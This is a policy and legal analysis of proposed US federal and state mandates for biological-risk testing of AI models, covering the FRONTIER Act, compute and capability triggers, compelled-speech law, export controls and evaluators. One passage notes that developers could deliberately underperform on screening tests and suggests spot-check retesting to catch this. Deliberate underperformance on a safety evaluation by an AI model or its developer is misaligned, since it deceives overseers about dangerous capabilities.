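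The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a June discussion draft from the same sponsors, would have preempted more state law. It barred states from "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" and counted pre-release evaluation as part of development. That would have ended state testing duties for genome models, while the draft's own duties applied only to frontier developers. States could still have regulated what happened at or after release, and the ban would have expired after three years, whereas Section 9 has no expiry date.

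The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the June draft would not override the California and Illinois laws. That seems doubtful for the laws' requirement to have a safety framework, because the draft's definition of development included deciding before release whether a model meets a safety threshold. The requirement to publish a report at release had a better chance of surviving. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

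### One national rule or state experiments

The usual argument for preemption is that developers should not have to follow fifty different sets of rules. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents the FRONTIER Act as a way to prevent a patchwork of state laws, and Levi and colleagues also see one emerging. So far the differences are small because the three states copied one another, and a company that meets the Illinois requirements will have done most of the work needed to comply with the other two states' laws. The argument would be stronger if states began to prescribe their own biological tests.

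Biological risk is a better reason for federal control. Federal evaluators can use classified knowledge of biological weapons that few state officials are allowed to see, and sending detailed test results to many state offices would make a leak more likely. Lehane likewise prefers federal technical assessments because Congress can set consistent rules on security and access to sensitive information. Leaving evaluation to a few large states also raises a democratic objection, since a hold imposed by California could delay a model for people in Ohio, who have no vote there.

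Supporters of state action reply that Congress has not passed anything. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, told the Washington Examiner that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". States can also try out ideas before the whole country adopts them. From 2028 Illinois will learn whether annual audits find real failures, and Congress could use the results to decide whether to copy the requirement. A few states may be enough to change national practice, since lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

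Justice Louis Brandeis made the classic case for state experiments in a 1932 dissent, arguing that one state could try something new "without risk to the rest of the country". His argument applies well to audit and reporting requirements, since an extra audit in Illinois does little harm in Ohio, but poorly to holds on open-weight releases, because one state's hold would delay the release for everyone. Congress therefore has a good reason to reserve release holds for the federal government, but a weaker one to stop states from requiring audits.

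The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write its main rules, but section 9, which preempts state law, contains no delay, so state duties could lapse before the federal ones were ready. Congress could avoid this by having preemption begin only when the federal rules take effect.

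## Which models and developers a mandate covers

A federal or state statute must define who has to comply, and developers need to know in advance whether it covers them. Legislators can choose among four triggers: the amount of computation used in training, the developer's size, the model's capabilities in tests, and the type of model or training data. Computation and company size are easy to check but are weak indicators of biological risk. Capability tests measure that risk much more directly, but someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law requires testing it.

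### Training compute

Engineers can usually estimate a model's training compute by multiplying six by its number of parameters (weights) and the number of tokens (units of data) it learned from. The larger version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion tokens, according to *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues. That gives an estimate of about 2.2×10^24 operations. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* gives 2.25×10^24 and describes Evo 2 as the largest biological model at the time. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations is about 44 times the guide's figure.

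A developer can calculate how many operations a training run will use before it begins, and an auditor can check the figure later against computing records. The Commerce Department's proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) would have required developers to report any training run above 10^26 operations planned for the next six months. Commerce estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and computing clusters.

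The count still depends on whether a multiplication followed by an addition is one operation or two. The proposed rule counted it as two. The FRONTIER Act doesn't specify, so a developer whose model used 1.5×10^26 operations by the proposed rule's method might count each pair as one and report 7.5×10^25, which is below the threshold. Adding a sentence to the bill that says how to count these pairs would fix this.

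Wang and colleagues object that compute is a poor proxy for harm. A threshold can catch a harmless climate model, for example, and miss a dangerous model that needed less computation. The FRONTIER Act covers only general-purpose models, so it would probably exclude the climate model. Thresholds also encourage companies to avoid regulation. When European rules singled out crops altered by recombinant DNA technology, seed producers turned to causing mutations with chemicals and radiation, which may be just as risky. An AI developer could similarly stop just short of 10^26 operations and improve its data, or train a smaller model on a larger one's answers. The FRONTIER Act counts later fine-tuning together with the original training run, which prevents a developer from avoiding the threshold by splitting its training into stages. It doesn't specify whether the larger model's operations count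 towards the smaller one's total.

Under the July text of the bill, the Commerce official in charge could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations by regulation but could not lower it. The official would have to review the threshold at least every two years, taking better algorithms into account. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, since they let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. The restriction assures smaller developers that an agency will not later lower the threshold to cover them. But if a dangerous ability became achievable at 5×10^25 operations, Congress would have to pass another statute to cover it.

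Wang and colleagues would accept technical triggers only as a last resort, where rules about use are impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harms. There is a good case that open-weight frontier chatbots meet these conditions, because a ban on misuse cannot recall weights that have already been released. For genome models, the hardest condition to prove is that the risk is plausible.

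### Developer size

Under the FRONTIER Act, the obligations of a developer that has trained a frontier model depend on its revenue and AI spending. A "large" frontier developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. A "very large" one has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a model, but only large ones need a safety framework and an annual audit, and only very large ones must hire an IVO. The agency may raise these financial thresholds but not lower them.

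Accountants can measure a company's size from its existing books, and large companies can afford the work. But size doesn't measure how dangerous a company's models are. A start-up that spent $3 billion on training before selling anything would not count as large under the Act, because it would not meet the revenue test. AI spending also includes security and evaluation, so a developer spending just over $1 billion could avoid an audit by cutting the work that the audit is supposed to check.

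A company might also divide itself to stay small. To prevent this, the bill combines the finances of a developer and its affiliates, but it defines affiliates by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that definition leaves out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. A court might still interpret it to include direct subsidiaries, but Congress could avoid the question by writing "directly or indirectly".

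### Type of model and training data

President Biden's 2023 order set the general reporting threshold at 10^26 operations and a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data" (Federal Register, 2023).

The larger version of Evo 2 exceeds the threshold more than 22 times over. *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, reports that the protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B exceeds it sixfold. The smaller version of Evo 2, with 7 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion training tokens, used about 1.01×10^23 operations by the usual estimate, so whether it exceeds the threshold could depend on how the operations are counted.

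A mandate triggered by training on biological data would cover models that a general compute threshold misses, and developers could tell whether it applied because they know what data they used. Without a minimum size, it would also cover much harmless research. Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* describes a dataset of more than 360 biological models. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* reports that tools for designing proteins and drugs made up about half the entries in a later version, while tools that predict the properties of pathogens were a smaller group.

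Adding a compute floor exempts many models, but not necessarily the safest ones. Epoch AI reports that the leading protein language models use about ten times as much training compute as specialized protein models. A floor of 10^23 operations would therefore tend to cover broad models and miss specialized ones, even if a specialized model was built for a more worrying task.

The order didn't define "primarily". A developer could mix text or images into its training data until biological sequences made up less than half. Congress could instead set a minimum quantity of biological data, or count only the operations used to train on it, so that adding other data would not let a developer avoid the mandate.

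### The three example models under both schemes

For the small firm in the table, assume that the original developer used 2×10^26 operations and the firm's fine-tuning added 10^21.

| | Company's chatbot model | University's genome model | Small firm's adapted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 3×10^26 | 2×10^24 | 10^21 by the firm, after 2×10^26 by the original developer |
| FRONTIER Act: "designed for generality of output"? | Yes | Arguable | Yes |
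| FRONTIER Act: above 10^26? | Yes, by a factor of 3 | No, one-fiftieth of it | Only if the original developer's operations count |
| 2023 order: mainly biological sequence data? | No | Yes | No |
| 2023 order: threshold | 10^26 | 10^23 | 10^26 |
| 2023 order: above the threshold? | Yes, by a factor of 3 | Yes, by a factor of 20 | Unclear, for the same reason |

The company is covered under both schemes. Under the FRONTIER Act, its finances would determine whether it also needed an auditor and an IVO.

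The university falls outside the FRONTIER Act on compute alone. It is less clear whether a genome model would meet the Act's other test, which requires a covered model to have broad training data, be "designed for generality of output" and adapt to a wide range of tasks. A genome model produces only DNA sequences, but Brixi and colleagues write that they emphasized "generalist capabilities over task-specific optimization" in Evo 2. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar ambiguity for a protein model under European law, where the compute threshold is lower. In the United States, the question will matter once someone trains a biological model with more than 10^26 operations.

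The 2023 order's biological threshold covered the university's model. The university could have argued that the reporting duty applied only to "companies", but Commerce explained in its 2024 proposal that the word could include academic institutions. It could also have argued that its model was too small, because the order defined a dual-use foundation model as having at least tens of billions of parameters. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* pointed out that the first Evo model, with 7 billion, did not meet that definition. A university model the size of Evo 2 would have been large enough. In practice, Commerce's proposal dealt only with the 10^26 threshold and left biological models to a separate survey.

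The small firm is the hardest to classify. The FRONTIER Act counts operations from the original training run and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If this means that the firm's fine-tuning is added to all earlier training, its model has just over 2×10^26 operations and the firm is a frontier developer. It would have to publish a report when it releases the model, although it performed only about one in 200,000 of those operations. But the Act defines a frontier developer as one that "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", and a court could decide that a little fine-tuning does not amount to training one.

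Commerce's 2024 proposal was clearer. It treated fine-tuning as training but applied the reporting duty to anyone conducting a run above 10^26 operations. The firm's run was far smaller, so it would not have had to report on a model it knew little about. A firm that removed a model's biological safeguards would not have had to report either, because removing them takes very little computation. Congress could address both cases by exempting ordinary fine-tuning and covering anyone who removes safeguards or adds specified biological data.

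### Measured capability

A capability trigger applies to any model that performs well enough on dangerous tasks, whatever its size. It could cover the genome model or the small firm's chatbot if either gave users material help with such tasks, and leave out a huge model that did not. The 2023 order's definition was partly a capability trigger. It described models showing "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security" or public health, for example by making it substantially easier for non-experts to acquire biological weapons. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

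A developer that never tests its model, or does so half-heartedly, may never discover that the mandate applies. The easiest solution is to require a cheap screening test for models that meet a compute or data trigger, and to impose heavier duties only if the score is worrying. The test would have to make it hard for developers to score low on purpose, since a low score would save them money. Government or independent evaluators could repeat a sample of the tests.

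### Vague definitions and fair notice

A capability trigger can be challenged as too vague, a problem that a numerical trigger mostly avoids. Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, which comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process, a court may strike down a law if people have to guess what it requires or if officials can enforce it however they like. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *Connally v. General Construction* (1926) to an Oklahoma law that required contractors on public projects to pay at least the "current rate" of wages in the "locality". It found both terms too indefinite to support criminal penalties.

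Courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation, especially when the penalties are civil or apply only to knowing violations. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to an Illinois village's licensing rule for shops that sold items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. It reasoned that businesses can plan ahead and ask officials what a rule means. But it also said that a law that threatens free speech must be clearer, and a developer publishing model weights would argue for that stricter standard.

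A challenger could draw on *Johnson v. United States* (2015). The Court struck down a federal provision that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes that presented "a serious potential risk" of injury. To apply it, judges had to imagine how someone would ordinarily commit the crime and then estimate how risky that was. The Court added that it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a risk standard to a person's actual conduct.

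If Congress copied the 2023 order's definition into a statute, the definition would fall on both sides of that distinction. Measuring how an existing model performs is like judging actual conduct. But the order also covered models that someone could easily modify to perform dangerously, so a developer would have to imagine what unknown people might do with unknown data and decide whether it counted as easy. The word "substantially" is less of a problem, since many laws use it, but the definition does not state which non-experts to test or what baseline to compare them against. The Amazon study showed that one model can be below a limit for uplift and above another for expert-level instruction.

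Uncertain measurements alone do not make a law vague. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Supreme Court distinguished a fact that is hard to prove from a fact that the law has failed to define. A statute could require a published test, a passing score, a comparison group and a minimum number of participants. Scientists might still dispute the result, but developers would know what they had to measure. A capability trigger written this way would probably survive a vagueness challenge, while one that covered any model posing "serious biological risk" could well be struck down if violations were crimes.

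Developers also need notice when the tests change. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Court set aside findings against broadcasters because the agency had tightened its indecency policy after the programmes aired. The FRONTIER Act gives developers at least 180 days' notice of changes to its numerical thresholds. Congress could require the same notice for changes to capability tests, perhaps with a shorter period for urgent dangers. It could also let developers ask for a ruling before release.

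### Pannu's proposal for a narrow class

Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who had co-written the 2024 proposal in *Science* and carried out the safety evaluation of Evo 2, proposed a more selective approach in testimony to a House subcommittee. *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* (Pannu, 2025) recommended that Congress let CAISI define the small group of biological models that could endanger society. CAISI would list "capabilities of concern", much like existing categories for sensitive laboratory research, and reassess the list at least every six months. It would also develop tests to run before a model's development and before its release. Bad results would lead to safeguards, which in extreme cases might include withholding the weights.

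The proposal combines a domain trigger with a capability trigger, and it avoids the main fault of the 10^23 threshold, which is that it covers many large biological models that are harmless. The center's guide similarly argues that only a very small number of biological models merit CAISI evaluation. A published list would give developers much better notice than a general phrase about risk. Frequent reviews would let CAISI add new models and remove those that turned out to be safe.

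But Pannu told the subcommittee that experts have no comprehensive shared understanding of which capabilities matter or how to test for them, so CAISI would have to write the list without settled science. A developer could also publish a new kind of model the week after a review, and the list might not cover it for nearly six months. A statute based on her proposal would need a provisional rule for such models, such as requiring developers to notify CAISI before releasing the weights of any biological model above a compute threshold. It would also raise the question of how much of the decision Congress may leave to an agency.

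Pannu separately proposed controls on a narrow band of pathogen data, with five levels of restriction. A testing mandate could use the same levels to decide which models it covers. A developer that trained a model of any size on the most sensitive data would have to test it, and would know this before training began. The mandate would also have to cover anyone who later adds such data to an existing model, which the fine-tuning of Evo 2 showed is possible.

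### Exemptions for research, small developers and open weights

The FRONTIER Act has no exemption for research or open weights. In practice, its thresholds exclude most universities and small firms, because few of them come near 10^26 operations. A biological mandate with a lower threshold would have to address researchers, small firms and open-weight developers directly.

Exempting research would protect the people most likely to use these models for medicine and least able to pay for tests. But an exemption for all noncommercial work would leave out much of what a biological mandate is meant to cover, including models like Evo 2, which a nonprofit institute released. Congress could exempt building and privately studying a model but not publishing its weights. The FRONTIER Act does something similar for frontier models, since sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count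 as deployment. With such an exemption, researchers at several universities could work on a genome model together before any release duty applied.

Small developers have a good case for lighter duties. A firm that makes minor changes to a tested model could rely on the original developer's results, unless the changes affected the model's capabilities in biology. Exempting small developers completely is harder to defend, because someone could release a dangerous model through a tiny company.

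Supporters of exempting open-weight models usually argue that outsiders can examine them for faults and that researchers can use them cheaply. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security accepts those benefits but notes that developers could give safety experts secure access to closed models instead. An exemption would also favor the one form of release that nobody can undo. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a review of the model's first year, reports more than 88,000 downloads from one website and more than 100,000 from another.

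The FRONTIER Act treats publishing the weights of a frontier model as a possible "substantial modification". A company that had offered only hosted access to its chatbot might therefore have to submit a new report when it published the weights. A mandate covering biological models could make the same distinction to reduce the burden on open science, by allowing free access to a hosted version while the developer completes the tests required before publishing the weights.

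## Duties to test, report and publish

A mandate may require developers to run tests, report the results to the government in confidence, and publish them. Bills tend to put all three duties in one section, but each raises a different constitutional question.

A duty to run tests regulates conduct, because the developer has to question its model and record the answers but doesn't have to tell anyone anything. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR*, the Supreme Court held that a rule requiring law schools to give military recruiters access regulated what the schools did, even though a school might have to send emails for the recruiters. A court would probably apply rational-basis review to a duty that only required testing, unless it regarded the model's answers as the developer's own speech.

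A duty to report lets officials check that the tests took place, but it also compels the developer to speak, which raises First Amendment questions. Such duties are very common. The Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), a ruling on an Oregon drug-pricing law, lists chemical makers' reports to the Environmental Protection Agency and device makers' reports of medical harm, among others. It also describes two cases in which other federal appeals courts easily rejected challenges to reporting duties, one about a tax form for large cash payments and the other about investment managers' quarterly reports of their holdings.

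A duty to publish is the most intrusive, because the developer must address the public, perhaps to the discredit of its own product.

### What a biological evaluation report contains

The most detailed template for such a report is STREAM, a voluntary standard set out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) after consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Under its 28 criteria, a report should explain which threat a test is relevant to, including what kind of attacker the developer has in mind. It should give the number of questions, the grading method, the exact version of the model and any safeguards that were active, since a model that refuses to answer will look less capable than it is. It should also give the scores with their margins of error, and the scores of a human comparison group.

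The developer should then explain what the score means, preferably by comparing it with a threshold set beforehand. In one of the standard's worked examples, the threshold is 60%, the level of a science undergraduate. A score below that is strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting ability, while a higher score calls for further tests.

McCaslin and colleagues advise developers to leave details that could help an attacker out of their published reports and give them to an independent body, such as a government institute, which then adds a statement to the report. A developer can black out the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps in a sample question and still show how hard the test is.

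STREAM covers written benchmarks, not red-teaming or uplift studies, and its criteria apply only to the reporting. A report could meet every criterion while describing a poor test or a dangerous model, though readers would at least be able to see that.

### When the government may compel speech

The government generally may not make people say things. In *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not force schoolchildren to salute the flag. The rule also covers statements of fact. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of their collections had gone to charity. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to a law that dictates what someone must say.

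Commercial speech has less protection than other speech. At its core, it is speech that proposes a transaction, such as an advertisement. Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that regulate it. The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require that disclosure. Under *Zauderer*, the government may compel a commercial disclosure that is "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to the government's aim, and not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

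*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made that test harder to meet. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which oppose abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or cheap services, including abortion. The Supreme Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice was about the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion is a controversial topic. The Court added that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings. Government lawyers would quote that sentence in defence of an AI mandate.

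Lower courts disagree about what counts as controversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, point out that the Ninth Circuit upheld a warning about radiation from mobile phones in 2019. Courts later rejected cancer warnings for the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. Scientists also disagree about how much AI models help people make biological weapons, so a compulsory warning label on a chatbot would be vulnerable to the same challenge.

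### Facts and opinions in the Ninth Circuit

The Ninth Circuit hears federal appeals from California, where several leading developers are based. In 2024 it blocked two of the state's disclosure laws. One, challenged in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court applied strict scrutiny because companies had to restate their policies in the state's terms and implicitly give opinions on disputed subjects.

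*NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned a law that required companies to report on whether their online services might harm children. The court concluded that making companies form opinions about harmful content turned them into censors for the state. It applied strict scrutiny even though the reports were confidential.

The following year, in *Stolfi*, the same court upheld, over a partial dissent, Oregon's requirement that drug makers explain large price increases. The majority thought a report to the government should face strict scrutiny only if it forces someone to make a political or ideological statement. It did not adopt that rule, because it found the price reports were commercial speech and would survive intermediate scrutiny.

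The closest precedent for an AI mandate is a ruling on climate disclosure from 9 November 2026, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. When Governor Newsom signed the two laws at issue in 2023, California became the first state to require such disclosures, as Stempel reports in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (2026). A divided panel reached different results for three kinds of information:

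- Companies must report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the majority treated these figures as factual commercial speech, comparable to product warnings for investors, and found that the duty probably survives intermediate scrutiny.
- They probably cannot be made to report emissions by suppliers and customers. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) notes that other companies hold the data, so the figures would often be estimates.
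- Nor, probably, can they be made to publish assessments of their climate-related financial risk. These involve predictions about future laws, lawsuits and reputational harm, as well as value judgements about how a business should respond.

The ruling decides only which claims are likely to succeed, and a larger panel or the Supreme Court may yet review it.

A case about AI is pending in the same court. Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued, and on 4 March Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe the ruling as a qualified victory for the state. Bernal found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people compare models on the market, but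 he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of *Zauderer*. He also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

On appeal, California argues that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

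### Three clauses compared

A mandate might require developers to disclose a model's score on a biological test. For a large company, this would resemble reporting its own emissions, because the score is a fact about a product on sale that customers or investors might use. A court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, and the government should win if it can show that disclosure does some good. In *Sanchez*, the majority credited studies finding that mandatory reporting had cut emissions by about 7% to 8%. Supporters of an AI mandate have no comparable study of published biological scores and would have to rely on other evidence.

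The analysis is harder for the other two developers. The university gives its genome model away, so a court might not regard the score as commercial speech. The court could then apply strict scrutiny, unless it took the more relaxed view of factual reports that the *Stolfi* majority preferred. If the small firm had to report how the original developer tested the model, it would be in the position of a company estimating its suppliers' emissions.

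A clause requiring developers to "state whether the model poses catastrophic risk" would be much harder to defend. The developer would have to predict what unknown attackers might do and how many people might die, which resembles the climate-risk assessments that failed in *Sanchez*. The government could reply that nobody favours biological attacks, whereas people disagree about hate speech and climate policy. That argument is serious, particularly since the Ninth Circuit explained in *Stolfi* that its 2024 rulings depended on the political or ideological nature of the opinions. But the danger of AI has also become a political subject, and under strict scrutiny the government would have to explain why it could not collect the scores and let CAISI draw the conclusion. Keeping the statement confidential would help, though confidentiality did not save the law in *NetChoice*.

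Courts elsewhere might take the same view. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), the federal appeals court in Washington struck down a rule that made some companies declare that their products had not been found "conflict free", a term from a statute on minerals from the Congo region.

A requirement to publish a risk framework falls between these two clauses. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the *X Corp.* judges suggested a state could require companies to disclose their terms of service and existing moderation policies. A safety framework that a developer has already adopted and written in its own words is similar. The requirement becomes harder to defend as the state prescribes more of the content. California's climate-risk law also required companies to describe what they were doing about the risks, and the court found the whole law probably unconstitutional.

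SB 53 is the existing AI safety law most vulnerable to a challenge based on this reasoning, because it requires public summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and California is in the Ninth Circuit.

### Safer drafting

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements, to tie disclosures to AI products and how people use them, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. That advice and the cases above suggest the following changes to a biological mandate.

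| Riskier wording | Safer wording | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State whether the model poses catastrophic risk | State the score, the threshold and whether the score exceeded it | All three are facts |
| Display an official warning | Publish the result, with any context the developer wants to add | The developer does not have to endorse a disputed claim |
| Publish the full results | File the results with an agency, which publishes the safe parts | *Riley* described this as a less burdensome alternative |
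| Report on other companies' models or users | Report on the developer's own tests | *Sanchez* rejected duties to report on third parties |

Most of STREAM's criteria would fit the safer column. Congress could leave the few exceptions voluntary, such as the criteria for stating an overall conclusion about risk and for predicting how well models will soon perform.

The statute should also include a severability clause, so that a court can strike down one duty and keep the others. The Ninth Circuit sent the climate case back to the trial judge to decide whether the valid emissions duties can survive without the invalid one. WilmerHale warns that the whole emissions law could be struck down.

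The legislative record also matters. xAI argued that the real purpose of AB 2013 was to root out bias in training data, quoting a legislative analysis as proof. Bernal rejected the argument because the quoted words came from a supporter's testimony and nothing in the law mentioned bias. Opponents of a testing mandate would have better evidence if its sponsor announced that it would make chatbots more responsible about politics.

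### The FRONTIER Act's release report

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how the developer sets risk thresholds, assesses each model against them and uses the results to decide whether to release the model or use it internally. The Act specifies no biological test, so a developer's duty to run one would come from its own framework and from the Commerce Department's minimum requirements for frameworks.

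Every frontier developer must publish the release report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Much of the report is routine, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The important items are each catastrophic risk assessment the developer carried out under its framework, the results, and how far it relied on outsiders. If the Act covered the small firm in the example, the firm would need no framework and might comply by listing the languages and reporting that it had made no assessments.

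The release report requirement looks fairly safe constitutionally if "results" means scores and thresholds. If Commerce required a written conclusion about whether the model could cause a catastrophe, the clause would closely resemble the climate-risk law. The Act reduces the danger of punishing honest opinions because its ban on knowingly false or misleading statements in the report exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

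The timing is lenient, especially for open weights, because readers might not learn the results until anyone can download the model. A developer that releases a model under confidentiality for security reasons may postpone publication, but it must send the report to Commerce by that release.

Developers may redact a report to protect trade secrets, their methods of preventing risk, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction in the published version, keep the redacted material for at least five years and send Commerce an unredacted copy. This resembles STREAM's approach, except that nobody has to tell the public whether the redacted material supports the published conclusions. Congress could have CAISI publish a short statement on whether it does. Because that statement would be government speech, it would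 not compel the developer to say anything.

The Act's confidential reports are easier to defend. They are mostly reports of events, like those that follow a chemical spill. A frontier developer must submit periodic summaries of risks from internal use, and must report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours of learning enough to believe it happened. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must alert law enforcement within 24 hours of discovering it.

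The reports are less confidential than the Act's wording suggests. Commerce must restrict them to staff who need them, but state attorneys general may also choose to receive them. The reporting section also has no exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records. That law's existing exemptions for classified material and confidential business information would cover much of the content, but an explicit exemption would be safer.

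### Export controls on the evaluators

A developer could break another federal law by running a thorough biological test. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes two sets of rules that restrict sharing sensitive biological information with foreigners. The Commerce Department's rules cover proprietary information on producing certain pathogens and toxins, and the State Department's rules cover information about agents designed or modified for military use. Both include a deemed-export rule, so they restrict sharing this information with foreign colleagues even within an American office.

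Many of the best evaluators are foreign. If a model produces controlled information during a test, an American who forwards the transcript to a British colleague may need an export licence. The Commerce Department's rules don't require a licence to send certain biological technology to the 43 members of the Australia Group, an association of countries that coordinate such controls. The State Department's exemptions for close allies do not cover biological agents. Getting a licence can take a month or more, while developers try to finish their evaluations in weeks.

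The exemption for published information generally does not cover a company's confidential test results. Evaluators are therefore most likely to need a licence to share the details that a developer redacts for safety. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer redact a report to comply with federal law, but that does not authorize anyone to show the full version to a foreign specialist.

Export controls also create uncertainty for Americans working only with other Americans. Commerce forbids them to provide any service that they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. Someone testing whether a model can be coaxed into describing dangerous work might worry about breaking that rule. Bloomfield and colleagues think such testing should not break it, but they want Commerce to confirm this. OpenAI listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" in a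 submission to the White House in October 2025.

Export controls also give developers a reason to test models before release, because a developer whose public model gave controlled information to foreign users might be responsible for an illegal export. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose narrow exceptions for approved organizations. These could cover only foreign specialists from low-risk countries and require staff screening, records for the government to inspect and regular audits.

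The agencies could make these changes without Congress, but a statute that requires the tests should also make them lawful. Congress could state that a good-faith evaluation under the Act does not count as assisting a weapons programme. Drafters could borrow wording from the federal law against developing biological weapons, which already exempts protective purposes and genuine research. Congress could also direct both departments to issue the exceptions before the first tests are due, and could extend a developer's deadline while a licence application is pending. Without such provisions, a developer could be penalised for missing a test or prosecuted for how it ran one.

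## Who sets the tests, who runs them and what access they get

A mandate to test for biological risk must also specify who designs the test, who runs it, and how much of the developer's model and records they may see. Congress could assign the work to the developer, an auditor the developer hires, an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by the government, or a government body such as CAISI. The FRONTIER Act relies on developers, auditors and IVOs, and gives CAISI no part in its audits or assessments.

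### What each evaluator can offer

A developer's staff know the model best. They can test unfinished versions, switch off the safeguards to see what the model could do without them, and rerun a test overnight. But they choose the pass mark, and their employer earns money if the model passes. Outsiders have less to gain from a good result, but they start out knowing less about the model and need the developer's cooperation.

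| | Who pays | Access to the model and records | Classified knowledge of biological weapons | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its customers and investors | Complete | Only if staff have clearances | Large at leading companies, small elsewhere |
| Hired auditor | The developer | Whatever the audit reasonably requires, under the FRONTIER Act | Only if staff have clearances | Depends on fees |
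| Licensed IVO | The developer | Whatever the assessment reasonably requires, under the FRONTIER Act | Only if staff have clearances | No federal licences exist yet |
| CAISI | Congress | What the developer agrees to share | Available through other agencies | About $10 million a year |

CAISI's main weakness is its small budget. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a request to House appropriators, reports that Congress gave CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, $1.85 billion the previous year, of which CAISI received $10 million. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reports. The June discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have given CAISI a role in overseeing IVOs and authorized $100 million a year for it, according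 to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank.

FAI points out that CAISI has no regulatory authority and argues that it doesn't need any. CAISI could develop testing methods that everyone respects, while other officials handle licensing and enforcement. This division would suit biology, because the best test questions may draw on classified knowledge. CAISI could keep those questions, run them itself and give an IVO only the score. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, IVOs don't have to employ anyone with a security clearance, but they may subcontract part of an assessment to a specialist, such as a biosecurity laboratory.

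### The yearly audit

The Act would require every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor within a year of enactment and every year after that. The auditor would report whether the developer substantially complied with its own safety framework, explain any important departures, and assess internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority.

As in Illinois, the auditor checks whether the large company followed its own framework, not whether the model is safe. If the framework requires only one easy benchmark and the company runs it, the auditor should report compliance, however dangerous the model is. The Commerce Department could rule out the weakest commitments through its minimum requirements for frameworks.

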